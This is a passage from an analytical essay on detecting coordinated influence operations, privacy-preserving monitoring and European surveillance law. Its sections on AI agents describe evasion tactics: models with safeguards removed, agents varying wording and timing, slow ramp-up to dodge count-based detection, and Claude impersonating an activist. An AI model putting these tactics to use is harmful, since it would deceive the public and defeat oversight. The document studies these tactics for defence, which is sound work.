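*The Test of Tests* (2023) describes a way to turn any ordinary test into a private one by running it on separate portions of the data. At an epsilon of 1, this method needs at most five times as much data to reach the usual 80% chance of detection. Networks may require more data than that, because splitting the accounts also separates the members of a group. If a platform divides a million accounts, 1,000 of them coordinated, into five equal portions, each portion contains 200 coordinated accounts out of 200,000. The signal needed for the spectral test then rises from 1.0 to 2.2.

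*Differentially Private Densest Subgraph* (2021) notes that naming the members of a dense group is much harder than estimating the group's density, but that the density alone would not be very useful for most purposes. Measuring manipulation is a partial exception, because the public mainly needs to know whether an operation exists and how large it is.

In *Node-Private Community Detection in Stochastic Block Models*, Klopp and Zadik (2026) prove that, for a simplified kind of network, reliably recovering everyone's group requires an epsilon that grows with the logarithm of the number of accounts. For a million accounts, that logarithm is about 14. An epsilon of that size allows one person's data to make a result about a million times as likely, which is no protection. This is expected, because a guarantee that hides whether any given account is in the data is incompatible with a list of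 accounts to remove. Whatever they publish, platforms will have to use ordinary records to decide which accounts to remove.

### What totals can detect and how to test it

On this evidence, aggregate data can reveal a campaign that is large compared with the normal variation in its topic, or one that lasts long enough for its effects to add up. It can also reveal some changes in the shape of a distribution. It can't distinguish a contractor's campaign from a genuine public scare, and it will usually miss a small operation in a busy debate.

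Aggregate output can include repeated joint actions, which totals leave out. Because dense clusters are so common, it should also include a second kind of evidence. In the tap-water case, "200 accounts on eleven phones" would be far more convincing than any coordination score, and it names nobody. The platform could start with the 10,000 accounts on a topic that stood out in the totals, instead of comparing every account with every other.

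It is still unknown whether totals with realistic privacy noise would pick out the right topics. The Amazon experiments used artificial attackers and exact histograms, and the Twitter tests used account records instead of totals. Researchers could find out by planting known campaigns on a live platform.

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes an existing model for such a trial, a yearly experiment by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia. In autumn 2025 the team bought fake likes, comments, shares and other engagement for 126 of its own posts on seven platforms. It identified 30,011 accounts that delivered the engagement, or at least 238 per post on average, close to the size of the tap-water operation. Because the team had bought the engagement, it knew it was fake without relying on a platform to identify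 it.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues used the purchases to check how well platforms remove fake accounts. After five weeks, platforms had removed about half of the accounts on average, ranging from 4% on TikTok to 96% on the Russian network VKontakte. The researchers did not test whether anyone could have spotted the purchases in published totals.

To test whether aggregate data can reveal a coordinated group, a team could buy posts and comments on harmless topics in randomly chosen weeks, from groups of 50, 200 and 1,000 accounts. One set of analysts would receive only noisy counts and distributions, and another would receive the results of account-level tests run inside the platform. Neither set would know which topics and weeks contained a campaign. Some of the other weeks should contain real surges of interest, so that the team can also measure how often analysts mistake these for campaigns,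 which is the error that matters most. With 100 campaigns of a given size, the margin of error on the detection rate would be about 10 percentage points.

The platform would have to agree, and the trial would pay people who sell manipulation. Bought engagement is also cruder than a careful political operation, so detecting it would not prove that totals can reveal the operations people worry about most. Failure would be more conclusive, because if analysts can't find 1,000 cheap accounts in the totals for a quiet topic, there is little reason to expect them to find accounts whose operators are trying to hide.

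## Whether accounts run by AI can still be detected

Operators who want to hide can now hand each account to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to browse websites and carry out tasks on its own. Iannucci and colleagues think coordinated accounts will always leave a trace because they have to align their messages and timing. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect agents to weaken that trace considerably (*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, 2025).

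In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues describe "swarms" of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms at once. They acknowledge that much of this is prediction.

### Why similarity could fade

Coordination detectors caught older bots easily because the bots copied and pasted their posts. AI agents can write new text for every post, use the slang of the group they have joined and post at different times from one another.

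Suppose the contractor's 200 agents each spread their five daily posts about tap water at random over 16 waking hours. A given pair would post within 60 seconds of each other on about 5% of days, as often as two equally active residents with the same hours. A detector with a 60-second window could not tell the agents from the residents. A longer window would find the agents if they still linked to the same website, but it would also flag every resident who shared the link.

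Schroeder and colleagues also expect agents to test many versions of a message, keep the ones that work, and stay in a community for months. The cost and pace of human staff limited earlier operations such as the 2016 Russian campaign on Twitter, and agents would remove much of that limit.

Schroeder and colleagues' main technical remedy is "always-on" detection, in which platforms would continuously scan live traffic for improbable coordination and outsiders would audit the detectors. Detection would be based on who is behind posts and whether accounts act together, so nobody would have to rule on what is true. Schroeder and colleagues also propose testing detectors against simulated swarms and setting up an international observatory to pool evidence.

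A detector that looks for improbable similarity between accounts will find less if AI agents really do remove that similarity. Schroeder and colleagues accept that detection will never be foolproof and that attackers will learn to imitate genuine grassroots campaigns. They aim to make manipulation more expensive, which is a more modest and defensible goal than perfect detection.

Always-on detection is also general monitoring. Audits could measure how often the detector is wrong, but they wouldn't address objections to the scanning itself. Schroeder and colleagues worry that governments could turn badly designed mandates into political weapons.

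They also propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them. This seems risky. In the earlier example of a platform with a million accounts, only 8% of the accounts that a very good detector flagged belonged to an operation. A shield based on that detector would mostly label ordinary people as bots.

### Campaigns run by agents

In September 2026 The New York Times reported on campaigns linked to China, Iran and two Israeli companies. According to a reprint, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), operators downloaded Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can copy and modify, and used them to build hundreds of agents. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated the messaging. American officials, speaking anonymously, said the operators had turned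 off the models' safeguards in most cases. The officials called this one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. People who knew the campaigns described them as crude.

One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, was founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises the findings about it. IntelEye's agents ran about 1,000 fake accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said it was doing defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models. He said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments were not very successful at boosting engagement.

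Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, but a company might also do it to show clients what it can sell. Either way, real voters were exposed to the posts without having agreed to it. It is unclear why the other 9,000 accounts failed. If platforms blocked them, that would be good evidence that existing defences work against agents, but the accounts may already have been unusable when IntelEye bought them.

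Meta's August 2026 report describes networks that the company disrupted for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, all of which used generative AI in some way, from profile photos to automated production of text and video. Meta says it found them all through behaviour, technical indicators and the connections between accounts, and that these signals are hard to hide completely, even with AI.

The most automated example was an Israeli network that apparently worked for several paying clients. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, four Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Some were the network's main accounts, which posed as local news sources, activists and religious groups. Others were automated accounts that used an AI service to write relevant comments under the main accounts' posts. The comments might fool a reader, but varying their wording does not hide that the accounts kept commenting on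 the same network's posts.

Meta's evidence comes only from networks it caught, so that evidence can't show how many agents escape detection. Meta says it had not yet seen threat actors use agents extensively at scale, and that defenders' advantage probably won't last indefinitely.

### Fewer posts, and office hours

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that accounts secretly promoting Russia or China on X halved their number of posts between 2024 and 2026, even though AI could have made it easier to post more. The company, which sells this kind of analysis, trained models to find the accounts. The accounts also posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping person's would. The median number of languages used by the pro-Russian accounts rose from two to six.

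The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. Two Six Technologies concludes that operators are mostly reusing old accounts rather than letting agents create new ones. But the study left out two kinds of accounts that agents would be good at running: those that push a single story and disappear, and those that discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia, Ukraine or China.

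The company's models had an average precision of 86% and recall of 83%, so about 1,400 of every 10,000 accounts they flagged would be flagged wrongly. The recall figure covers accounts like those the analysts already knew how to recognise, and nobody can calculate recall for accounts that fool the analysts too. The study also can't show that AI caused the slower posting, which could instead be a response to stricter enforcement by X.

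Other operators have barely tried to look human. *An old dog with no new tricks* (Maristany de las Casas, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group on extremism and disinformation, covers the Russian operation Matryoshka before Germany's regional elections. It describes 269 posts made on X on 21 days between 24 June and 1 September. About 40% of the videos seemed to have AI voiceovers, some imitating celebrities. But only seven of the posts were in German, and the operation reused videos from earlier campaigns and got candidates' names and parties wrong.

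Matryoshka posted only from Monday to Friday, between nine in the morning and nine at night. If its 21 posting days had fallen at random in that period, the chance of none falling on a weekend would be about 1 in 5,700. The schedule shows that an operation can use AI for its content and still leave an obvious human trace, because people decide when to publish. It doesn't prove deception, since a party's press office might keep the same hours.

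Its audience looked artificial too. One post went from nine views to 114,600 within minutes. Another, from an account with two followers, had 110,200 views and no comments. Julia Smirnova of the German research centre CeMAS called Matryoshka's reach "mostly inauthentic", according to the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters.

### What AI companies can see

A social media platform sees an influence operation once its posts are published, but the company whose AI model wrote them may also have seen the instructions, the drafts and the operator's reports to superiors.

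OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. One group asked in Chinese for English comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices, and posed online as Americans from various backgrounds. These users also asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which described how they built believable accounts and avoided looking coordinated. OpenAI judged from this material that they were probably a social media team at a private company working for provincial governments, which the comments alone could not have shown.

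OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how a few promotional posts led the company to a much larger deception in August. Russian users had asked for posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that ranks countries by "sovereignty". OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. It shared its findings with Meta, which removed related accounts.

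A Russian operation in Latin America shows even better why these records matter. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October, calls it "Dark Clark". The operation ran a fake research centre that hired local people. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians and wrote much of the published research themselves. No detector of AI text or coordinated accounts would flag real people publishing their own work.

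Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and those reports revealed both the operators and campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). OpenAI's report also covers an Iranian network that invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*).

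Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. In one, a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake local news sites. The sites took opposite political positions depending on the intended audience. On 11 September 2025 they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The sites shared infrastructure, which let Anthropic trace them all to a single Claude account.

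Another operation, linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then imitate him in live conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know. These conversations wouldn't appear in any dataset of public posts, so a coordination detector couldn't find them.

Once material leaves Claude, Anthropic depends on platforms and outside researchers to learn what happened to it, and sometimes to find an operation at all. It discovered one case after a tip from a group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner, and another after a tip from OpenAI. Jessica Brandt, who used to direct the US intelligence agencies' center on foreign influence, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that AI companies should regularly publish reports on such operations, as social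 media companies do. That seems right, since other investigators can act only on what they hear about.

### How far these campaigns reached

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One content stayed in one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five, its highest rating so far, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

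| Operation | What AI did | Reported reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts on data centres and tariffs | Wrote comments, made images, edited work reports | Category One | OpenAI |
| Kenyan posts praising a minister | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | Category One | Anthropic |
| French agency's 70 news sites | Wrote and rewrote articles | Category Two | Anthropic |
| About 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at Malaysia | Built the system that ran them | Category Two | Anthropic |
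| International Burke Institute | Wrote promotional posts | Low Category Three; about 200 followers for its Facebook Pages, 10,000 to 20,000 for each related Telegram channel | OpenAI, Meta |
| Israeli network for hire | Wrote comments automatically | About 32,500 followers for its Facebook Pages and 248,000 on Instagram | Meta |
| Russian-backed radio station in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Category Four | Anthropic |
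| Dark Clark | Mostly wrote internal reports | Category Five | Bot Mutiny |

Follower counts are a poor measure of influence because some followers may be fake. Even so, the two operations with the highest ratings relied on a real radio station and on real researchers. Operations built mostly on fake accounts and websites, the kind agents are best suited to run, have so far stayed near the bottom. Anthropic also found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material.

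That could change as agents improve. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can raise both the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether the campaigns change public opinion.

### The cost of reading conversations

An AI company that looks for influence operations has to run its detectors over conversations in which people ask a chatbot about illnesses, debts and marriages. Unlike people who post publicly, these users assume nobody else will read what they write. Staff then read a few of the conversations, which may belong to innocent people.

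The companies also have to decide which political activity counts as manipulation. Two of Anthropic's nine cases supported opposition movements, the Iranian exiles and a Bangladeshi party that had lost power. Both involved plain deception, and the Bangladeshi operator called his own output "fake news". But an activist who asks for 50 versions of a slogan makes much the same request as the Kenyan operator, who used the same prompts to advertise shops. A critic quoted by the American radio station WDBO objected to companies making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. The objection is fair, especially because the companies share some findings with governments.

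Anthropic has tried to reduce how much analysts read with Clio, a system it introduced in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Another model describes the remaining groups, and a final check removes descriptions that could still identify someone. Analysts see a topic, such as "writing posts about an election", and its size, but not the conversations.

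In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics Anthropic already knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In 2024 it exposed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. In 2025 Anthropic said its investigators had used Clio's methods in cases that included a commercial influence network. Anthropic also uses Clio for published research on how people use AI at work.

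Clio is a good example of aggregate output, but its 94% accuracy on common topics is weak evidence that it can find a rare operation. The minimum group size is a bigger problem, because one account can't form a group of its own. A propagandist with a single account is therefore hidden by the same rule that protects the privacy of a user with an unusual illness. Anthropic's September report describes removing a single account in five of its nine cases, including the account behind the 70 news sites. Even when a group does look suspicious, someone has to open the accounts behind it to ban them.

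### Models on the operator's own computers

None of this works if the operator downloads a model and runs it on private machines, because no company then holds the prompts or can close the account. The campaigns in the New York Times investigation used open-weight models, though some operators may have rented access to them from a hosting company that could keep records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says that the Chinese operators' strategy for what they called "cyber special operations" emphasises running Chinese models on local computers.

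The AI companies' reports therefore overrepresent operators who were careless or who badly wanted an American model. OpenAI says it can't tell why two Chinese operations used ChatGPT to criticise American AI. As open-weight models get better, operators will have less reason to risk being detected by an AI company. If the companies' reports then describe fewer operations, this might only mean that operators have switched to open-weight models.

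Monitoring conversations more closely wouldn't close this gap. It would probably push more serious operators toward local models, while ordinary users, who have no reason to switch, would lose privacy.

### Experiments with agents

Few published studies test detectors against a group of AI agents trying to hide on a live platform. The closest evidence comes from simulations and one experiment on Reddit.

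In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Ye and colleagues simulated agents with a propaganda goal among agents that behaved like ordinary users. They compared three arrangements: the propaganda agents only shared a goal, they also knew who their teammates were, or they discussed tactics and voted on a plan. Better-organised agents connected more tightly to each other, told more similar stories and synchronised their reposts more closely. Knowing their teammates produced nearly as much coordination as discussion and voting.

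These are the traces that account-level detectors look for, and the agents produced them without human guidance. This is decent evidence that agents don't automatically look independent. But agents told to stay inconspicuous might behave differently, and the study measured coordination but not how many real users a detector would wrongly flag.

Researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments over about four months in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They didn't tell the forum's users, who were furious when they found out in April 2025. The researchers said nobody in the forum had raised the suspicion that AI wrote the comments, but Reddit said its systems had caught many of the accounts. Readers evidently couldn't recognise the text as AI-written, but Reddit had evidence besides the text. The accounts weren't pretending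 to be a crowd, so the experiment is better evidence about detecting single AI accounts than about detecting swarms.

### What each method loses

AI agents do the most damage to detection methods that compare public posts. Agents can vary their wording and posting times, which makes it harder to find coordinated accounts by looking for similar text or posts made close together in time. Outside researchers usually have only public posts, so this affects them more than it affects platforms.

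Login records, devices and payments are harder to vary because each additional phone or connection costs money, however good the writing is. Operators can still pay to keep their accounts separate. Meta describes an Iranian network that used clean devices and disguised its connections to reduce such overlaps. But the contractor would need closer to 200 phones instead of eleven. If detection comes to depend more on these records, vetted researchers will have a better reason to request them, though the records are more sensitive than posts.

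Cheap accounts weaken methods like that of Guo and colleagues, which look for accounts that recur across distorted batches. With IntelEye's 1,000 working accounts, an operator could run five campaigns of 200 accounts each without reusing any. But new accounts have no followers or reputation, so an operator who kept switching to them would largely give up the lasting identities that are supposed to be a swarm's main advantage.

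Varied wording affects topic totals least. The contractor's agents still have to post about tap water, and their 1,000 posts a day would raise the topic's count by 3.3 standard deviations if its daily standard deviation is normally 300. With the privacy noise from the earlier example, the rise would be 1.9 standard deviations. The rise is the same whether 200 accounts write those posts or 1,000 do. However, the platform needs software that can recognise the topic in any wording, and it has to process everyone's posts even though it publishes only a count.

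Growing slowly is a better way for a campaign to avoid detection by total post counts. Suppose the agents publish ten more posts each day than the day before, until they reach 1,000 a day after 100 days, and the platform compares each day's total with the average of the previous 30 days. The campaign never raises the total more than about 155 posts, or half a standard deviation, above that average, because the average already includes its earlier posts. The platform could compare with the same month last year instead, but public debate changes a lot in a year for reasons unrelated to manipulation.

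AI affects volunteer panels less. They could rarely identify operators even before AI, and the number of members they need depends on how many people saw a campaign, regardless of who wrote it. Panels may become more useful if agents move from public posts to private messages, which nobody else is measuring, but they would then also collect messages from volunteers' real friends.

If every kind of detection gets worse, platforms could ask accounts to prove that a person is behind them. Schroeder and colleagues like this approach but list serious problems. Millions of people have no identity documents, biometric checks create new privacy risks, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents need anonymity. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously and repeating the checks to make hijacking harder. That is better than a real-name rule, but a contractor could pay 200 people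 to verify accounts for its agents, and pay them again for each repeat check.

### Evidence that would settle it

Meta and Schroeder and colleagues disagree mostly about operations that nobody has caught, so more lists of caught ones won't settle the dispute, but comparing the results of two independent searches could. Suppose AI companies find 20 agent-run networks from prompts alone, and a platform's records show that it had already found 12 of them. That would suggest the platform catches around 60% of such networks, although with only 20 cases the true figure could be from about 40% to 80%.

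Nobody can currently do this calculation properly, because the companies tip each other off and mostly don't publish who found what first. They could start recording this without releasing anything about users. The estimate would still leave out operators who run models on their own computers, who may be harder to catch.

A live trial would cover that gap. The planted campaigns proposed for testing totals could include some run by agents on a local model and others run by people. Both kinds would use the same number of accounts and posts, on equally harmless topics. One team would look for them using only public posts, another using the platform's technical records and a third using noisy totals. If the agents evaded only the first team, Meta would be right that existing defences still work, but outsiders would need non-public data to check. If they also evaded the second, Schroeder and colleagues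 would be right about the danger, but scanning everyone continuously for coordination would be hard to justify because it would find so little.

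## Rules that would keep monitoring from becoming surveillance

Scanning that finds little is also hard to defend in a European court. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a government may intrude on private life only if it has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and if the intrusion is "necessary in a democratic society". France similarly requires limits on speech to be necessary, suited to their purpose and proportionate. The Conseil d’Etat, the government's legal adviser, applied this test to a bill on foreign interference in *Avis sur un projet de loi* (2026).

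In the tap-water case, monitoring is suitable only if it can find the contractor's accounts. It is necessary only if something less intrusive, such as counting posts, would not be enough. It is proportionate only if finding the contractor justifies the intrusion on residents who post about their water.

### What the law allows

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, adds purpose limitation, which bars an organisation from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it stated when it collected them. The GDPR also gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions, except for data that people have manifestly made public. That exception fits a post better than a coordination network, which shows which accounts act alike. A resident who posts a complaint about the water has not made public the fact that she behaves like forty members of a protest group.

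The leading case on bulk collection is *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in May 2021. British intelligence had tapped internet cables and searched what passed through them. The court allowed this in principle but required safeguards at every stage, because the intrusion grows as an agency moves from collecting data to searching and reading it. It found that Britain had violated the European Convention on Human Rights because a minister, not an independent body, approved the collection, warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms, and analysts could search for an identifiable person without prior internal approval.

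Public posts are less sensitive than private messages, but the Convention still covers them. In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the same court held that public information can be part of private life once the authorities systematically collect and store it. In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), it ruled for a peaceful protester in his nineties. The police had recorded his attendance at demonstrations in a database on extremism, and the court found that they could justify collecting the records but not keeping them without a definite time limit.

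The US Constitution restricts much less. The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, doesn't generally protect what people knowingly show to the public. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term phone location records even though a phone company held them, but that ruling did not cover public posts. The First Amendment limits what officials may do to people because of their speech, which is why courts ruled against the deportations of foreign students, but it doesn't stop officials from reading that speech. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the court ruled that people could not sue over the Army's monitoring of political activity merely because the program's existence had a chilling effect.

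The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions, including one for authorised law enforcement. But it protects only citizens and permanent residents, so a student on a visa can't rely on it.

European law also limits what governments can demand of platforms. The Conseil d'Etat notes that the Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids placing online services under a general duty to monitor, although a court may order a service to act against specific content that the court has examined. A law requiring the always-on detection that Schroeder and colleagues propose could conflict with this ban. Platforms may still scan voluntarily, and the DSA requires the largest ones to reduce risks to elections, so the boundary isn't obvious.

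### France's written limits

France has gone further than most countries in writing down what a state monitoring body may do. Viginum, which detects foreign digital interference, had 56 staff at the end of 2024. It belongs to the general secretariat for defence and national security and is not an intelligence service. A decree created it in July 2021. A second decree, issued that December after an opinion from the data protection authority, CNIL, allowed it to process personal data automatically (Confrontations Europe (2024)).

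Viginum classifies something as foreign digital interference only if it meets four conditions. A foreign actor must be involved, directly or indirectly. The content must be manifestly inaccurate or misleading, and its spread must be deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated. The operation must also threaten the nation's fundamental interests. Viginum's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, said in May 2026 that monitoring French actors is not part of its job, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 69* (2026).

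Viginum (2025) set out its collection rules in its activity report for 2024. The government changed several of them in early 2026, when it merged the two decrees into one. Nicolas Roche, who heads the secretariat, explained the changes at a closed hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 68* (2026).

| | Earlier rules | Since early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where Viginum may collect | 16 named services, including Facebook, TikTok, Telegram and the forum Jeuxvideo.com, each with over five million monthly visitors in France | No minimum audience |
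| What it may collect | Public content only | Public content only |
| How long it may keep the data | At most four months | Slightly longer |
| What the ethics committee does | Receives all analyses, makes recommendations, reports publicly each year | Also supervises the work day to day, including collection, and publishes an opinion on Viginum's annual report |

The earlier rules let Viginum create an account to read a service, but not access closed groups or private messages. They also banned facial recognition and voice identification.

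Roche said the audience threshold had to be removed because some operations start on very small platforms. They do, but people on a small forum may expect only a few others to read them. He also described the platforms that Viginum now needs to reach as more "confidential and closed". Viginum is limited to public content, and content on a closed platform may not be public.

Keeping data longer has a better justification. Marc-Antoine Brillant, who runs Viginum, told the Assemblée nationale that his staff can link an operation to a known network in six hours, but may need two and a half months if the network is new. That is more than half of the old four-month limit. Still, Viginum could keep an operation's web addresses and technical traces for years and delete everyone else's posts.

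Limiting Viginum to foreign interference protects French people less than it seems to. In 2024 the agency detected 259 inauthentic phenomena and linked 174 to foreign digital interference. It examined the other 85, about a third, without establishing that link. These were not necessarily French campaigns, but investigators can't know where an operation comes from before they look, so a foreign-only mandate restricts what they may pursue more than whose posts they read. The British army's 77th Brigade had the same problem.

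At the end of 2024, the ethics committee had eight members, including a chair from the Conseil d'Etat, a researcher and two journalists. One member was also deputy head of the interior ministry's cyber command. The committee is attached to the secretary general, who is responsible for Viginum, so its independence depends a lot on its members.

Members of parliament have mostly questioned Viginum's conclusions rather than its data collection. At the April hearing, Arnaud Le Gall, of the left-wing party LFI, asked why Viginum had blamed Russia for an operation against one Paris candidate but had blamed nobody for operations against three of his party's candidates. Dhiver told the Assemblée nationale in May that Viginum had traced an operation against the party to a private company in Israel but could not identify the company's clients from open sources.

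Sylvie Josserand of the far-right National Rally questioned whether the European Commission's plans were proportionate. She quoted a Viginum report from September 2025 that put false information at only 0.16% of the time people in France spend on media. Brillant replied that he didn't recall the publication and that his service deals with interference, not false information. The distinction matters because, he said, about 80% of operations use true material. But the 0.16% figure is still a good reason to require evidence of harm before widening the monitoring.

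Viginum found four or five large operations during the 2026 municipal elections, and Roche described their visibility as fairly low. The secretariat published a bulletin every Friday, even when it had nothing to report. Bulletins like these let the public judge the threat, but they don't show how often Viginum collected posts it had no reason to read. The ethics committee could publish that number, along with how many collections it questioned.

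The bill that the Conseil d'Etat reviewed shows how a measure's purpose can widen during drafting. Its title referred to foreign interference, but its new urgent court procedure covered false information from any source. The Conseil d'Etat proposed a different title and pointed out that the government had described no domestic cases. It also removed economic and scientific interests from the list of grounds, limited the procedure to serious and imminent threats, and let publishers ask the judge to lift an order. The bill concerns removing posts, not collecting them, but having an adviser review a proposal before it takes effect is useful in both cases.

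### European bodies and a global observatory

The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, monitors foreign manipulation worldwide from open sources. It now wants to be an operational "sword", using its analysis for sanctions, platform regulation and closer links with law enforcement. This could hurt the companies that sell manipulation, but it also brings the people who detect manipulation closer to those who punish it, even though EEAS itself defines the behaviour as mostly legal. The EEAS glossary lists "inducing self-censorship through systemic surveillance" among the methods hostile states use to suppress information, and it is fair to judge European monitoring by the same standard.

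The European Centre for Democratic Resilience, part of the EU's plan for a "democracy shield", would help governments share analyses, tools and methods. France, which leads a working group on common standards, insists that the centre must not become a European Viginum. Dhiver told the Assemblée nationale that it must have no operational powers and must not follow national debates or collect data on them.

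France's main concern is sovereignty, and its own service would keep collecting posts. But the restriction also helps privacy because it avoids a second archive of the same posts, which governments don't need in order to compare methods and totals.

Schroeder and colleagues propose a broader "AI Influence Observatory" made up of universities, civil-society groups and international institutions. It would agree on standards of evidence and help its members respond faster. Members would work from "narrowly defined, privacy-preserving inputs", and approved researchers could analyse data in protected environments. Journalists and whistleblowers would supply other evidence. An impartial body would check the claims in the worst international cases and publish a report.

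A network like this would be harder for one government to capture than a single agency, and it could compare operations across platforms. But Schroeder and colleagues don't specify what data it would receive, and the privacy risk depends on that. Weekly totals from each platform would expose almost nobody, while coded account records from ten platforms would make a better surveillance archive than any government has now.

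Schroeder and colleagues want regulators to use the observatory's reports as evidence for enforcement and economic sanctions, although the observatory itself is not meant to impose penalties on anyone's reputation. Once regulators use the reports this way, governments will care who sits on the observatory. The proposal describes a network of independent groups in one passage and governments launching the observatory in another. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information and may not want to constrain tools that help their campaigns. A government could fund the observatory to study foreign operations, then lose interest when it began studying the ruling party's contractors. Independent funding and published reasons for declining a case would help, though the American visa bans show that a hostile government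 can also punish researchers it doesn't fund.

### What each limit stops, and what it costs

A minimum group size prevents anyone from publishing a figure about one person. It also hides an operator who works through a single account, a limitation that Anthropic's Clio shares. Someone can get around the minimum by subtracting one total from another or by using fake accounts. If the minimum is 30, an official could ask about 29 accounts that he controls plus one that belongs to an activist. Random noise prevents both tricks, so it should be used together with the minimum.

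A public privacy budget records every query run on the data and the epsilon each one used. It stops officials from secretly querying the same neighbourhood repeatedly. It also reveals when a privacy promise is weaker than it sounds, since an epsilon of 1 every 30 days adds up to about 12 over a year.

Keeping the total at 1 for a whole year makes detection much weaker, by an amount that depends on the noise. The contractor's week of 7,000 posts would stand out by only 0.5 standard deviations with Laplace noise and simple addition, and by 3.1 with bell-curve noise and a one-in-a-million allowance for failure. A rise of 3.1 standard deviations is enough to notice on one topic that someone already watches, but among 10,000 similar topics, about ten would rise that much by chance every week.

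Short retention periods stop an agency from building files on people, which was the problem in *Catt*. They also make slow or new operations harder to investigate. Keeping technical traces longer than posts makes up for much of this, as long as "technical traces" doesn't come to include data from the phones of everyone who posted.

A ban on searching by person would stop a minister's office from looking up a critic. It would have to cover more than names, because a search for one MP's slogan or one group's petition finds nearly the same people as a search by name. The ban would also stop investigators from following up a tip about a particular account. In the British case, the Strasbourg court required prior approval for search terms tied to an identifiable person. That is a sensible exception to the ban if someone outside the team gives the approval.

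Separating detection from punishment would have mattered most to the foreign students. Viginum is a partial model because it only describes operations. Intelligence services gather proof of who is responsible, platforms decide whether accounts break their rules, and judges decide whether an election was fair. Each handover takes time, and the detecting agency may never learn whether it was right. The separation also fails if that agency hands over a full list of accounts whenever another agency asks.

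Requiring investigators to meet a stated threshold before they examine accounts prevents them from searching without specific grounds. But an operator who knows the threshold can stay below it, so investigators also need to be able to act on other evidence, such as a specific tip from an AI company or signs that accounts share phones. A complaint about what people are saying should not be enough to justify examining their accounts.

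Notice and appeal would let people correct a false label, like the one the British government put on Julia Hartley-Brewer. Telling an operator too early would ruin an investigation, so notice should go out when the inquiry closes, with a fixed deadline. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account for apparent coordination, with a process for false positives. It is reasonable to tell the account holder, but telling the public would be a mistake because most of the flagged accounts may be innocent.

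An independent audit does not reduce how much manipulation an agency can detect, but it costs money and lets another group of people see the records. The auditors' most important job is to read the log of searches, which may be the only evidence of misuse if an agency keeps only totals.

An expiry date forces a government to argue for the system again. If the argument fails, analysts lose the record of normal activity they compare new campaigns with. The American experience is discouraging, since Congress gave Section 702, a law on foreign intelligence surveillance, an expiry date and then extended the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. An expiry date works better if renewal requires published results, such as how many operations the system found and how many innocent people had their accounts examined.

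### The tap-water case under these rules

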